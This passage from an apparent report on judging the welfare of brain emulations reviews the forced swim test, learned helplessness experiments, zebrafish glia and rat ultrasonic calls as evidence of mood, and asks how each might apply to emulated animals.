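| Likely cause | Reactions to sugar | Reactions to quinine | Climbing for four pellets | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost pleasure | Fewer liking reactions | Normal or stronger | Probably less | Motor neurons for licking are less active |
| Lost motivation | Normal | Normal | Less | Chooses four pellets when there is no barrier |
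| Faulty mouth model | Weak | Weak | Normal | Motor neurons are active, but the mouth hardly moves |
| Too much fatigue | Normal | Normal | Less | Also slow to climb away from danger |
| No fatigue | Normal | Normal | Almost always | Climbs just as readily after hours of climbing |

The pattern in the first row can occur in animals. In *The subthalamic nucleus keeps you high on emotion*, rats with damage to a small region deep in the brain made fewer tongue movements in response to sugar, but their disliking reactions did not change. The second row matches the animals with altered dopamine. Real results may be less clear, because an emulation could lose both pleasure and motivation, and a faulty body could hide either loss.

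## The forced swim test and the meaning of floating

The forced swim test records when an animal stops trying to get out of water, much as an effort task records when it stops working for food. Roger Porsolt and his colleagues introduced the test in 1977 as a quick way to find new antidepressants. Many researchers have since used it to decide whether an animal is depressed, which requires different evidence than showing that the test can identify antidepressants.

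### From swimming to floating

The experimenter puts a rat in a cylinder it can't escape, filled with water too deep to stand in. The rat swims, dives and tries to climb the walls, but gradually spends more time floating with its nose above the surface. After 15 minutes the experimenter takes it out. The next day the rat goes back in for five or six minutes and starts to float almost at once. An antidepressant given in the 24 hours before this second swim makes rats float less.

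*Despair-associated memory requires a slow-onset CA1 long-term potentiation with unique underlying mechanisms* reports a typical case in which 12 rats floated for 40 percent of the first five minutes of a 15-minute swim, 87 percent of the next five and 94 percent of the last five. In a five-minute test the next day, they floated 56 percent of the time. Another 12 rats swam for only five minutes on the first day and floated about 40 percent of the time on both days. The first group's increase on the second day therefore depended on the last ten minutes of the first swim, which those rats had spent mostly floating.

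Mice usually swim only once. According to *ARRP Guideline 30 The forced swim test in rats and mice*, from New South Wales, Australia, the swim lasts six minutes and the experimenter times how long the mouse floats during the last four. Experimenters leave out the earlier 15-minute swim because it makes mice float very consistently, which presumably gives a drug little room to change the score.

De Kloet and Molendijk (2016), in *Coping with the Forced Swim Stressor*, call the test extremely productive for drug screening. Different laboratories seemed to get similar results, the procedure took two days, and a laboratory could test many compounds with it.

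### Despair, saved energy or a change of coping style

Porsolt called the floating "behavioral despair", meaning that the rat had given up hope of escape. Molendijk and de Kloet (2022), in *Forced swim stressor*, argue that rats learn that they cannot get out, and float to save energy. Other researchers interpret floating as a switch in coping style, from actively fighting a threat to passively waiting for it to end. Passive coping may also save energy, but on this account an animal might float early because of its temperament.

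The best-known evidence for energy saving comes from a 1988 paper by Nishimura and colleagues. According to *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety*, they left rats in the water for up to two hours and noted which ones sank. Rats that floated more in the first 15 minutes, rather than struggling, were more likely to stay afloat, so early floating seems to have been the better strategy.

This result is weaker evidence against despair than it looks. Some rats may be more buoyant, which would make it easier to float early and help them stay up longer, even if they had learned nothing. A useful response can also come from a low mood. If mood works as an expectation about how things will go, as Paul and Mendl suggest, a pessimistic rat would start saving energy sooner, and natural selection might have favored low mood partly for that reason.

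Experiments on familiarity are harder to reconcile with the idea that floating reflects despair. Borsini and colleagues found that rats floated more if they had already spent time in the cylinder, even if the cylinder had been empty or had held only 4 centimeters of water at the time. A rat has little reason to despair in an empty cylinder, but it can learn there that the walls have no exit.

Memory matters in the two-day version. *Making Memories of Stressful Events* reports that the learned floating depends on glucocorticoids, adrenal stress hormones that also strengthen a rat's memory of a cage where it was shocked. Research groups in Utrecht and Melbourne found this independently. Molendijk and de Kloet add that tricyclics, an older class of antidepressants, impair rats' retention of the learned floating. Some drugs may therefore reduce floating in the test partly because they weaken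 the memory of the first swim.

The experiments that produced the floating percentages above also provide the most direct evidence for despair. Some rats had an unstable floating platform in the water during their first swim. They could hardly stay on it, but escape at least seemed possible. Only the rats without a platform floated more the next day. If the two swims were equally stressful, the difference must come from whether the rats could do anything about their situation.

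Learning would explain this result just as well, because the platform gave the rats a reason to keep trying. The finding may also not be robust. Molendijk and de Kloet cite a 1982 experiment by O'Neill and Valentino in which an escape route made no difference to how much rats floated. They also note that learned floating does not carry over to inescapable shocks, whereas a general helplessness should.

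In *Mapping the evolution of the forced swim test*, Brandwein, Leenaars and colleagues (2026) catalogued all 3,907 papers on the test in rats from 1977 to the end of 2021. They conclude that the field is still divided over whether floating shows despair or adaptive coping and learning. They want researchers to agree on an interpretation, rely on the test less, and use it, if at all, as one part of a larger set of tests for depression. Their database of setups and drugs should help laboratories avoid repeating experiments. But the test's wide use doesn't show what it measures, and the lack of agreement after 44 years is a bad sign.

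### Why one score fits several causes

A simple model shows why experiments have had such trouble separating these explanations. Suppose a rat starts out believing that the cylinder has an exit with probability *q*. If there is one, each minute of searching has a probability *f* of finding it. After *n* minutes without success, the probability that an exit exists has fallen to

*q*(1 − *f*)ⁿ / (*q*(1 − *f*)ⁿ + 1 − *q*).

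The rat's chance of getting out in the next minute is *f* times this. It keeps swimming while that chance is greater than *c*, the effort of swimming for a minute, measured as a fraction of the value of getting out. The table uses *f* = 0.3.

| Rat | *q* | *c* | Starts to float |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rat, first swim | 0.5 | 0.05 | After 5 minutes |
| Pessimistic rat | 0.3 | 0.05 | After 3 minutes |
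| Rat that has seen the cylinder before | 0.3 | 0.05 | After 3 minutes |
| Rat that tires easily | 0.5 | 0.08 | After 3 minutes |
| Ordinary rat, second swim | 0.14 | 0.05 | At once |
| Rat for which swimming costs nothing | 0.5 | 0 | Never |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Low mood can make a rat float early, and so can experience or weak muscles. The ordinary rat starts the second day with the belief it had reached after five fruitless minutes on the first, so it floats immediately, and real rats float almost as soon. Nothing in the model represents despair. An experimenter who sees a rat float after three minutes cannot tell whether it is unusually gloomy or has correctly worked out that there is no exit.

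Comparing stressed with unstressed animals doesn't fully solve this. Weeks of stress might lower a rat's mood, but they might also weaken it or change how quickly it learns, and either effect would change how long it floats.

### The record as a drug screen

The UK government's Animals in Science Committee's *Advice on use of the forced swim test* (2023) lists published reports of reduced floating for every class of licensed antidepressant. The list includes ketamine, which works differently from the older drugs. This standard is fairly easy to meet, because one positive report per class is enough, regardless of how many negative results there were.

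Several kinds of drugs that are not standard treatments for depression reduce floating. NC3Rs' *Position paper* (2024), from the UK's national center for reducing and replacing animal experiments, mentions some antipsychotics, some anti-anxiety drugs and stimulants. Stimulants may simply make animals move more, but they are not clear-cut false positives, since doctors have used them to improve mood in elderly and dying patients. The Animals in Science Committee partly disagrees about anti-anxiety drugs, citing Porsolt's finding that those with no antidepressant effect do not reduce floating.

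Misses are harder to count, because a company that drops every compound that fails in mice never learns which ones would have helped people. NC3Rs and the committee therefore regard the test's ability to detect new kinds of antidepressants as unproven, and the committee thinks researchers need to keep rechecking it as new treatments appear.

The campaign group PETA wants to end the test. PETA's *The invalidity of the forced swim test* (2026) relies partly on an analysis, co-written by a PETA scientist, that identified 109 compounds large drug companies had put through the test. None is now an approved treatment for depression. But companies had tried fewer than a third of them in depressed people, so for most of them nobody checked the test's prediction. The Animals in Science Committee also points out that drugs drop out of development for many reasons.

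A high failure rate would not by itself make the screen useless. Suppose 5 percent of candidate drugs would relieve depression, and the test selects 90 percent of those but also 20 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, it selects 45 that work and 190 that don't. About four out of five selected drugs fail in patients, but 19 percent work, compared with 5 percent of all candidates. It is unknown whether the real figures are close to these, particularly for new kinds of drugs.

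### Why the screen does not make it a mood test

Antidepressants could reduce floating in animals that were never depressed, just as stimulants help people with narcolepsy but also keep healthy people awake. Floating therefore need not be a sign of depression, even if antidepressants reduce it. The Animals in Science Committee explains that antidepressants may compensate for depression instead of reversing its cause, and that a drug screen requires only a consistent change in behavior.

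The timing also counts against the mood interpretation. Most antidepressants take weeks to help patients, but they reduce floating within a day. NC3Rs partly answers this by pointing out that a single dose can change how people process emotional information, even in healthy volunteers. That helps explain why a one-day screen might work, but it doesn't show that the untreated animal was in a low mood.

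The committee found no scientific evidence linking any behavior in the test to any aspect of human depression. It reviewed 18 British research licenses that allowed the test, and none of those that mentioned depression specified how floating related to the symptoms doctors use to diagnose it. NC3Rs calls the test's use as a model of depression "indefensible". It suggests alternatives including sucrose preference and judgment bias tests, which also have weaknesses but are at least somewhat connected to what depressed people report.

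### The case for keeping it

Most scientists who still defend the test don't claim that it measures mood. The University of Bristol's *Forced swim test case study* says the university's researchers used forced swimming to study how the brain copes with and adapts to stress. Stress contributes to depression and many other illnesses, so the university expects this knowledge to help patients eventually. It limited swims to five minutes for mice and six for rats. The case study describes floating as an adaptive response to being unable to escape, not a result of exhaustion, which is close to Molendijk and de Kloet's view.

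The university announced in January 2025 that it had stopped using the test, but said this was because the research project was about to end. It still maintains that no non-animal method can replace the test.

License holders who answered the Animals in Science Committee's questionnaire also said that the obvious substitutes, such as electric shocks, long periods of restraint or hanging a mouse by its tail, may be even more unpleasant. The committee accepted that the forced swim test might be justifiable for stress research and for screening antidepressants, if applicants explain why they need it. NC3Rs notes that 15 minutes of restraint is enough to raise a mouse's stress hormones, so experimenters who only need a stressed mouse have other options.

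None of these arguments supports using the test to find out how an emulation feels. Stress researchers use the water to cause a bad state, whereas someone worried about an emulation's welfare wants to detect one that already exists.

### Restrictions since 2023

Several governments and funders have acted on the distinction between screening drugs and measuring depression. In its 2023 report, the Animals in Science Committee recommended that British regulators reject any project that used the forced swim test as a model of depression or to study anxiety. That December, the NHMRC (2023), Australia's national medical research council, banned both uses in new projects it funds. For any other purpose, it requires robust evidence that the test is valid and that no alternative would do.

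The New South Wales parliament went further and passed a ban on the test on March 14, 2024. Researchers who already had permission can continue and have that permission reissued once, according to the state government's *Animal Research Amendment Act 2024*.

In the UK, the responsible minister, Lord Sharpe, accepted all of the committee's recommendations and said he aimed to eliminate the test once suitable alternatives had been validated (*Letter from Lord Sharpe of Epsom*, 2024). In August 2025 the government put the committee's papers and the minister's reply on one page, *Use of the forced swim test* (2025).

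The next policy change came in November 2025, with the UK government's *Replacing animals in science*. The government expects regulators to assume that the test's harm outweighs its benefit unless an applicant shows otherwise, and it aims to support the validation of alternatives for the remaining uses by the end of the current parliament. Later that month, in a written answer to parliament titled *Animal Experiments*, Hanson (2025) put the number of licenses at three, down from nine. All three expire by 2028, but the government may still approve new ones for drug screening and stress research.

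The test is now rare in Britain. The Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* records 93 uses, all on mice, down from 250 the year before. Of these, 53 were actually a memory test in which mice look for a hidden platform, which counts as forced swimming if the experimenter removes the platform. *Re‐Evaluating the Forced Swim Test* (Barai, Pogakula and colleagues, 2026) lists India among the countries that now restrict the test.

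### Virtual water

These restrictions apply to living animals and would not stop anyone from putting an emulated mouse in a virtual tank. The test would be easy to set up because it needs no training or reward. But the emulated mouse's score would depend heavily on how engineers had modeled the water and the mouse's body.

Whether a virtual mouse can float depends on its weight and volume. A mouse that weighs 25 grams and has a volume of 26 milliliters is slightly lighter than the water it can displace, so it floats when it stops moving. If an engineer enters a weight of 27 grams and leaves the volume unchanged, the mouse sinks whenever it rests and has to keep paddling. The experimenter would record no floating and might conclude that the emulation was in a good mood.

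Cold and fatigue are harder to get right. Real water can make a small animal hypothermic, but a physics engine built for walking may not model heat at all. The British licenses allowed water temperatures from 16 to 30°C, and the Animals in Science Committee warns that temperature does not affect behavior in any straightforward way, so an engineer who left out the cold could not easily predict whether the error would raise or lower the score. The committee also lists water depth, tank width and whether the experimenter changes the water between animals. An emulation with no sense of smell would not detect any scent that an earlier animal had left in the water.

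If swimming uses no energy, an emulation has no reason to float to save it. In the model above, *c* is then zero, and even a miserable emulation should keep searching for an exit as long as it thinks there is any chance of finding one. Making swimming use a realistic amount of energy could make the same emulation float, with no change in its mood.

Letting an emulation swim without using energy, which no laboratory can do with a living rat, could in principle help to decide between the explanations. If floating is a way to save energy, it should disappear when swimming uses none, whereas despair should make the emulation float anyway. The result might still be ambiguous, because a brain copied from a living animal would have habits and instincts from a world in which swimming is tiring. It might float at first and only gradually learn that it doesn't need to.

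In the two-day version for rats, an emulation whose connections cannot change would have no lasting memory of the first swim, so it would float no sooner on the second day. The same might happen if it could learn but had no stress hormones. A researcher who expected despair to appear on the second day could mistake either limitation for resilience.

Calibrating the virtual body against unstressed living mice, as for effort tasks, would catch large errors, but two errors can cancel out. Muscles that tire too quickly make an emulation float more and a body that is too heavy makes it float less, so an emulation with both faults could float for a normal amount of time. Comparing how the emulation and the mice move, how fast they tire and how their bodies sit in the water would be a better check than comparing floating time alone. Even with a perfect match, floating would be hard to interpret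 because it has several causes in living mice too.

### The fear the test depends on

The swim is unpleasant whatever floating means. The NHMRC lists possible harms including isolation, fatigue, hypothermia, inhaling water and distress at being trapped. British regulators class the harm as moderate, or as severe if the animal swims to exhaustion.

Operators could design the simulation so that an emulation couldn't drown or get too cold, but the emulation would not know that, and an accurate copy of a mouse's brain would presumably be as frightened as a mouse. If they also made the water seem harmless, the emulation would have little reason to try to escape, and the time at which it stopped trying would mean nothing.

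Restoring a snapshot makes this worse. A living rat can learn from its first swim that someone eventually takes it out. An emulation restored to a point before that swim never learns this, because every run is its first swim. A hundred six-minute runs would add up to ten hours of subjective time for an animal that has just found itself trapped.

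## Learned helplessness and the finding that passivity is the default

No animal can get out of a swim tank, so an experimenter can't tell whether animals float because there is no exit or because the swim is long and unpleasant. Learned-helplessness experiments separate these two causes by exposing two groups of animals to the same harm and letting only one group stop it.

Research on learned helplessness began by accident. In *From helplessness to controllability*, Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) recall that two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania had given dogs electric shocks paired with a tone. The dogs later failed to escape shocks in a different box, although they only had to jump over a barrier. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, students in the same laboratory, set out to learn why.

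### Three groups of dogs

Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, strapped three groups of eight dogs into a hammock with a panel on either side of the head. The first group received 64 shocks to their hind feet, about 90 seconds apart, and could end each one by pressing a panel. The second group received 64 shocks of the same strength, but their panels did nothing. Each shock lasted as long as the first group's average for that shock. The third group received no shocks.

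A day later, the experimenters put each dog in a box with two compartments and a shoulder-high barrier between them. The lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. The shock stopped when the dog jumped the barrier, or a minute after the lights had dimmed. Each dog had ten trials.

| Treatment on the first day | Dogs that failed to escape on nine or ten trials | Average failures in ten trials | Average time to jump (60 seconds if the dog never jumped) |
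|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks the dog could end | 0 of 8 | 2.6 | 27 seconds |
| The same shocks without control | 6 of 8 | 7.3 | 48 seconds |
| No shocks | 1 of 8 | 2.3 | 26 seconds |

The dogs with working panels had received as much shock as the dogs without them, but they escaped about as well as dogs that had never been shocked. The difference between the two shocked groups must therefore come from controllability, which means whether anything the subject does changes what happens to it. Comparing only shocked dogs with unshocked ones would have left pain, fear or exhaustion as possible explanations for the failures.

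The experiment was small, and Seligman and Maier had dropped two dogs from the group with working panels because the dogs never learned to use them. To check whether this had biased the result, they tested one of the two in the box 48 hours later, and it escaped normally. This offers little reassurance, because earlier dogs had also escaped normally if they first entered the box 48 hours after inescapable shocks. Still, if both dropped dogs had failed, the count would have been two failures in ten dogs against six in eight.

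Later experiments showed that individual dogs differ in how they respond to inescapable shocks. *Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) reports that about 150 dogs received such shocks between 1965 and 1969. Two thirds then failed to learn to escape, and the other third seemed completely normal. About 5 percent of dogs that had received no earlier shocks also failed to learn.

### The original theory

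Maier and Seligman defined control by comparing two probabilities. An animal controls an outcome if it can do something for which

*P*(outcome | action) ≠ *P*(outcome | no action).

Suppose that a shock ends within a second 20 percent of the time when a dog presses a panel, and just as often when it doesn't. Pressing then has no effect on the shock, even though relief sometimes follows it. The dog can discover this only if it also learns what happens when it doesn't press. The proposal that dogs compare the two probabilities was bold in 1967, because most psychologists thought that animals merely repeated actions that had been followed by relief.

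According to the original theory, the dogs without control learned that nothing they did affected the shocks and expected the same in the new box, so they had no reason to try. This expectation also made it harder for them to learn from a successful escape. Some helpless dogs jumped the barrier once, ended the shock, and then sat through the next one.

The helpless dogs were physically able to jump the barrier. Some crossed it between trials, and a dog that had sat through many shocks would often jump across when the experimenter opened a door on the far side. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) relieved the dogs' passivity by repeatedly forcing them to make the movement that ended the shock.

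The theory didn't explain why the effect of inescapable shock usually vanished in two or three days, when something a dog has learned about the world should last longer. (Five of the six helpless dogs from 1967 still failed every trial a week later, but they had already failed in that same box.) The theory also didn't explain why inescapable shocks disturbed animals' sleep and made them more fearful and less sociable.

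### Passivity without learning

In *Learned helplessness at fifty*, Maier and Seligman (2016) wrote that their original theory "got it backward". They now think passivity is the unlearned reaction to any prolonged harm. An animal can instead learn that it has control, and this learning prevents the passivity.

Maier and Seligman changed their minds about whether passivity is learned because of work on the dorsal raphe nucleus, a cluster of about 30,000 neurons in a rat's brainstem. About a third of these neurons release serotonin, and a long series of inescapable shocks activates them intensely. Their serotonin increases fear when it reaches the amygdala and inhibits escape when it reaches part of the midbrain. If experimenters block the activation, either during the shocks or during the later test, the rats escape normally. If experimenters activate the serotonin neurons with a drug instead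 of shocks, the rats later behave as if they had been through inescapable shock. This is the best evidence that passivity need not be learned, because those rats had no earlier shocks to learn from.

The raphe also explains the time course. Its serotonin neurons carry receptors that normally limit the neurons' firing. Inescapable shock makes these receptors less sensitive for a few days, and during that time even five minutes with a young rat triggers a large release of serotonin.

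The raphe probably can't detect control by itself, since it lacks the necessary signals about touch and movement. The inputs that excite it are equally active whether or not a rat can end the shocks. Information about control seems to come from the prelimbic cortex, part of the medial prefrontal cortex. When the rat's action ends the shock, prelimbic neurons excite inhibitory neurons in the raphe, which quiet its serotonin neurons.

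### Switching the prefrontal cortex off and on

Experimenters now use a wheel instead of a panel. In *Coping with stress produces differential systemic and brain corticosterone patterns* (Levy, Frank and colleagues, 2026), one rat received 100 tail shocks and could end each one by turning a wheel. A second rat received shocks of the same length, but turning its wheel had no effect. When the first rat responded quickly, the next shock took more turning to stop, up to four full turns, which kept the shocks between three and five seconds long.

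Baratta and colleagues describe what happened when researchers used drugs to silence or activate the medial prefrontal cortex during the shocks.

| Medial prefrontal cortex during the shocks | Could the rat end the shocks? | Later escape from shock in another box |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | Normal |
| Normal | No | Poor |
| Silenced | Yes | Poor |
| Silenced | No | Poor |
| Activated | No | Normal |

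The rats with a silenced prefrontal cortex learned to turn the wheel as fast as other rats, and it ended their shocks just as reliably, but they still became helpless. The rats with an activated prefrontal cortex had no control over their shocks, yet escaped well later. The protection therefore comes from activity in the prefrontal cortex, which control normally produces, rather than from control itself.

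Earlier control also protects against later harm. Rats that had been able to end shocks did not become helpless when a dominant rat defeated them a week later on a different floor of the building. In adolescent rats, the protection lasted at least 56 days. When experimenters stopped the prefrontal cortex from making new proteins after the first session, the rats still got the immediate benefit of control but lost the later protection.

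Both theories predict this protection, so it does not decide between them. Seligman and Maier had already shown in 1967 that dogs did not become helpless after inescapable shocks if they had first learned to escape in the box. The silencing result is harder for the old theory to explain, because rats that could stop every shock had no reason to learn that nothing they did mattered. A defender could reply that the rats learned to turn the wheel without registering that it worked. But silencing the prefrontal cortex made no difference to rats without control, so their passivity did not depend on anything it might have learned.

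*Is Learned Helplessness Learned* (2021) argues that there still isn't enough evidence to abandon the original theory. The experiments show that rats can become passive without learning that they lack control, but they don't rule out the original theory, because a rat in an ordinary experiment might also learn this somewhere else in its brain.

Recent papers still describe helplessness as learned. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, do so and propose that people could also be taught a sense of control. *mPFC Synaptosome Proteomics Reveals Novel Pathways and Muscarinic Receptor Changes* (2026), a study of mouse prefrontal synapses, attributes failures to escape to "maladaptive learning". Neither paper was designed to test the two theories against each other, so their use of the old description is not evidence for it. Mi, He and colleagues (2026)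 add to the known circuit in *The Hypothalamic Orexin–Medial Prefrontal Cortex Pathway Modulates Susceptibility to Depression*, tracing part of the difference in susceptibility among male mice to a pathway from the hypothalamus to the prefrontal cortex.

### What the escape test misses

Nearly all the evidence on this circuit comes from males. Female rats turn the wheel as well as males do, but control doesn't protect them. Baratta and colleagues attribute this to how females learn the task. A rat can learn an action as goal-directed behavior, which depends on what the action achieves, or as a habit, which the situation triggers regardless of the result. Females seem to learn wheel-turning as a habit, and habits don't engage the prelimbic neurons that quiet the raphe. When experimenters blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the females' prelimbic cortex, the females relied more on the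 goal-directed system, and control then protected them.

Stress hormones are a poor substitute for the escape test. Control over the shocks makes a large difference to how male rats behave later, but no difference to how females behave. Levy and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they measured corticosterone, the main stress hormone in rats, right after the shocks. Males averaged 42 micrograms per deciliter of blood with control and 41 without, while females averaged 49 with control and 64 without.

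Shocks also reduce male rats' preference for sucrose by the same amount whether or not the rats can end them. Male rats that could end the shocks later escape normally but still have a weaker preference for sucrose. If that weaker preference reflects low mood, the escape test misses it. Helplessness also wears off in days, whereas Willner's stressed rats took more than two weeks to recover their preference for sucrose. The escape test probably measures one consequence of severe stress rather than mood in general.

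### Glia that stop a fish from swimming

Zebrafish larvae also give up when their attempts to swim keep failing. In 2019 Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues reported that this depends partly on glia, the non-neuronal cells that surround and support neurons. Each failed attempt activates neurons that release noradrenaline, which raises the calcium level inside the glia. The level reflects how many attempts have recently failed, and when it gets high enough, it triggers activity that stops the fish from swimming.

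In *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025) held zebrafish larvae in gel with their tails free and projected moving stripes beneath them. A larva normally swims along with the stripes to hold its position. The larvae kept swimming as long as each tail movement shifted the stripes the way real swimming would. When tail movements no longer shifted the stripes, the larvae struggled harder at first and then went still for tens of seconds.

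Noradrenaline causes both reactions. It quickly makes the fish swim harder, and more slowly raises calcium in the glia. The glia then release ATP, and enzymes outside the cells convert it into adenosine, which activates neurons that suppress swimming. Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, made the larvae less likely to give up but did not change how much they struggled. Because drugs can affect many kinds of cell, the researchers also bred fish whose glia pumped calcium out, and these fish stayed passive for less time.

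Stillness that lasts less than a minute is far too brief to be a mood, and futility may not be its only cause. *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use* (2026) reports that stimulating the same noradrenaline neurons changes swimming and breathing much as a shortage of oxygen does. Inescapable shock also makes zebrafish larvae immobile, and this is a closer parallel to the rat experiments. *Larval Zebrafish as a Model for Mechanistic Discovery in Mental Health* reports that the ventral habenula, a brain region, becomes overactive as the larvae switch to passivity. Its counterpart in mammals is one of the inputs that excite the dorsal raphe.

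Flies also respond to whether they can control a stressor. In 2013 Zhenghong Yang, Martin Heisenberg and colleagues heated a fly's chamber whenever the fly stopped walking and turned the heat off when it started again. A second fly got the same heat at the same moments, whatever it did. The flies without control came to walk more slowly and rest longer and more often. Since both flies received the same heat, heat damage can't explain the difference.

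A fly has no prefrontal cortex, so it must register control in some other way, possibly involving its glia. *Potential and Realized Impact of Astroglia Ca2+ Dynamics on Circuit Function* describes fly larvae in which chemical relatives of noradrenaline raise calcium in glia, which may lead to a release of ATP and then adenosine, as in the fish. But those experiments concerned reactions to smell and touch, and nobody has shown that glia make flies helpless.

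### A passive emulation and a persistent one

Suppose an emulated rat sits still in an unpleasantly bright cage, although pressing a lever would dim the light. It may be in the state that prolonged harm produces in living rats, or its prefrontal cortex may be emulated incorrectly. If the connections from the prelimbic cortex to the raphe are too weak, having control over a harm will never quiet the raphe's serotonin neurons, and the emulation will react as if it couldn't stop the harm.

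Passivity caused by such a fault would still be a reason for concern. An emulation that gets no relief from having control might be worse off than a living rat in the same cage, and its operators would have caused the problem when they built it.

Engineers could test the connection by stimulating the emulated prelimbic neurons and checking that the serotonin neurons fire less, as they do in living rats. Watching the emulation learn to press a lever would not reveal the fault, because rats with a silenced prefrontal cortex learned to turn the wheel at the normal rate. The stimulation test also requires no shocks, and it is doubtful whether anyone should give emulations inescapable shocks. However, the test would not show that the emulation can detect when it has control.

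An emulation that never gives up is no more informative. A zebrafish model with only neurons would probably keep struggling however bad its state was, because it would lack the glia that make a real fish stop. A rat emulation could have a similar error if engineers let serotonin neurons simply excite their targets, as in Eon Systems' virtual fly. Activity in the raphe might then drive escape instead of inhibiting it.

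Engineers could replace the glia with a single number that rises with each failed attempt and fades between attempts, but small errors in it would matter a great deal. Suppose each failure adds 1 to the count, after 10 percent of the previous count has faded. After *n* failures the count is

10(1 − 0.9ⁿ),

which can approach 10 but never reach it. If the emulated fish stops swimming when the count reaches 8, it gives up after 16 failures. If an engineer sets the threshold at 11, it never gives up at all. Engineers would need to set both the fading and the threshold from recordings of living fish, and the emulation's persistence would then partly reflect how well they had done so.

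Even a perfect emulation could persist after severe stress, since a third of the shocked dogs did.

### Control over a lamp

Operators could give an emulation control over light, temperature or food and see whether it learns to use that control. For example, they could put an emulated rat in a slightly cool cage where pressing a lever turns on a heat lamp for 30 seconds.

The three-group design still works with a lamp. An experimenter would start three copies from the same snapshot. The first copy can turn on its lamp with a lever. The second copy's lamp comes on at the times recorded from the first, whatever the second copy does. The third copy spends the same time at a comfortable temperature without a lamp. Each copy then gets a new task, such as pulling a chain to dim a bright light, and the experimenter records how quickly it learns.

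Using copies of one emulation would also remove a weakness of the animal version, because the copies start out equally sensitive. A rat that finds shocks unusually painful can learn to end them quickly if its wheel works, but if its wheel does nothing, it has to endure them until its partner ends them. Differences in sensitivity between rats can therefore look like effects of control.

An emulation might fail to use the lever only because it never discovered what the lever does. The experimenter could borrow from the 1968 dog experiment and first guide every copy's paw onto its lever a few times. An emulation that still doesn't learn may be in a low mood, but it may also have poor memory or a faulty sense of temperature, or be comfortable in the cool. Repeating the test from a snapshot saved before any stress would at least show whether the emulation could learn then.

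Success needs checking too, since the emulation might press out of habit. Suppose the lamp comes on in 90 percent of the minutes in which the emulation presses and in 10 percent of the others. The difference, 80 percentage points, measures the emulation's control over the lamp. The experimenter can then make the lamp come on in 90 percent of all minutes, whether or not the emulation presses. A goal-directed emulation should then press less, because pressing no longer achieves anything, while one that presses out of habit should carry on.

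An emulation that passes this check can detect control and is still motivated enough to use it, but passing doesn't rule out low mood. For example, male rats that could end their shocks learn new escape tasks well but have a reduced taste for sugar.

The mild version also can't show how an emulation would cope with serious harm. Maier and Seligman once predicted that food an animal couldn't control would make it slow to learn how to get food later. Their newer account gives little reason to expect this, because food doesn't put the raphe under prolonged stress. If the copy without control over its lamp learns the new task as fast as the others, the lamp may have been too mild to matter. Practice with a lamp also might not protect an emulation later, since activating rats' prefrontal cortex without shocks didn't protect them.

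A mild test can even miss an animal's past helplessness and detect its past control instead. In the warm spot test, rats on a cold cage floor compete for one warm place. Baratta and colleagues report that rats which had been able to end shocks a week earlier pushed their rivals away more often and held the spot longer. Rats given the same shocks without control held it about as long as rats that had never been shocked.

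## Calls, play, sleep and behavior in the home cage

Rats call more when they can control a light. *Biological Functions of Rat Ultrasonic Vocalizations, Arousal Mechanisms, and Call Initiation* (Brudzynski, 2021) describes an experiment in which some rats could switch a light off for five seconds by poking their noses into a hole. For a second group, the light went on and off at the same times whatever they did. The rats with control poked more and made more ultrasonic calls, which are too high-pitched for people to hear. The rats called without training, and the experimenters needed only a microphone to record them.

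Play, sleep and everyday behavior in the home cage can also provide evidence about mood without training or added stress. But it is hard to separate valence (whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant) from arousal (how excited or alert an animal is). A rat fleeing an attacker and a rat play-wrestling with a cagemate are both highly aroused, so a measure that rises in both can't be used to distinguish distress from enjoyment.

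### Two kinds of rat call

Adult rats make short calls at around 50 kilohertz when they play, mate or expect food. They make mostly longer calls at around 22 kilohertz when they detect a predator, lose a fight or get a shock.

Tickling a rat can set off the higher calls. According to *Rat tickling*, a 2017 review, Jaak Panksepp and Jeffrey Burgdorf developed the technique in 2000 to imitate the rough play of young rats. The experimenter touches the back of the rat's neck, then turns the rat over and tickles its belly.

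Hinchcliffe, Mendl and Robinson (2020), in *Rat 50 kHz calls reflect graded tickling-induced positive emotion*, tested whether rats that call more also enjoy tickling more. Sixteen male rats learned to dig for food in two materials, one after 30 seconds of tickling and the other after a control procedure. When the rats later chose between the materials, they preferred the one they had dug in after tickling. The more a rat had called during tickling, the stronger its preference (r = 0.89). With 16 rats, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.96, which is strong even at the low end. This is evidence about valence, because the rats' choices showed which experience they had found better, but it concerns half a minute of pleasure rather than a mood.

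Drugs shift the calls in the expected directions. Sundarakrishnan and Clarke (2022), in *Stable long-term individual differences in 50-kHz vocalization rate and call subtype prevalence*, cite evidence that amphetamine, cocaine and morphine favor trills, a warbling type of 50-kilohertz call. Morphine withdrawal favors flat calls, which stay at one pitch. *Ultrasonic Vocalizations Emission across Development in Rats* reports that rats make more 22-kilohertz calls as a threat gets worse and fewer after anti-anxiety drugs.

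Brudzynski argues that every rat call expresses emotional arousal, which comes from two opposed brain systems. One uses dopamine and produces 50-kilohertz calls, and the other uses acetylcholine and produces 22-kilohertz calls. If so, the type of call indicates valence and the number of calls indicates arousal, so a count that mixes the two types is a poor measure of welfare.

The division has exceptions. A rat that enters another's territory makes mostly 50-kilohertz calls until it loses the fight. Males make long 22-kilohertz calls after mating, even though nothing bad has obviously happened. Separating trills from flat calls helps, but *Muscimol injection into the ventral posterolateral nucleus of the thalamus* (2026) notes that researchers still have no definitive way to classify 50-kilohertz calls. Silence is also ambiguous. In *What do ultrasound vocalizations really mean in rats* (2024),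 rats in pain made fewer calls of both types, and a local anesthetic restored the calls.

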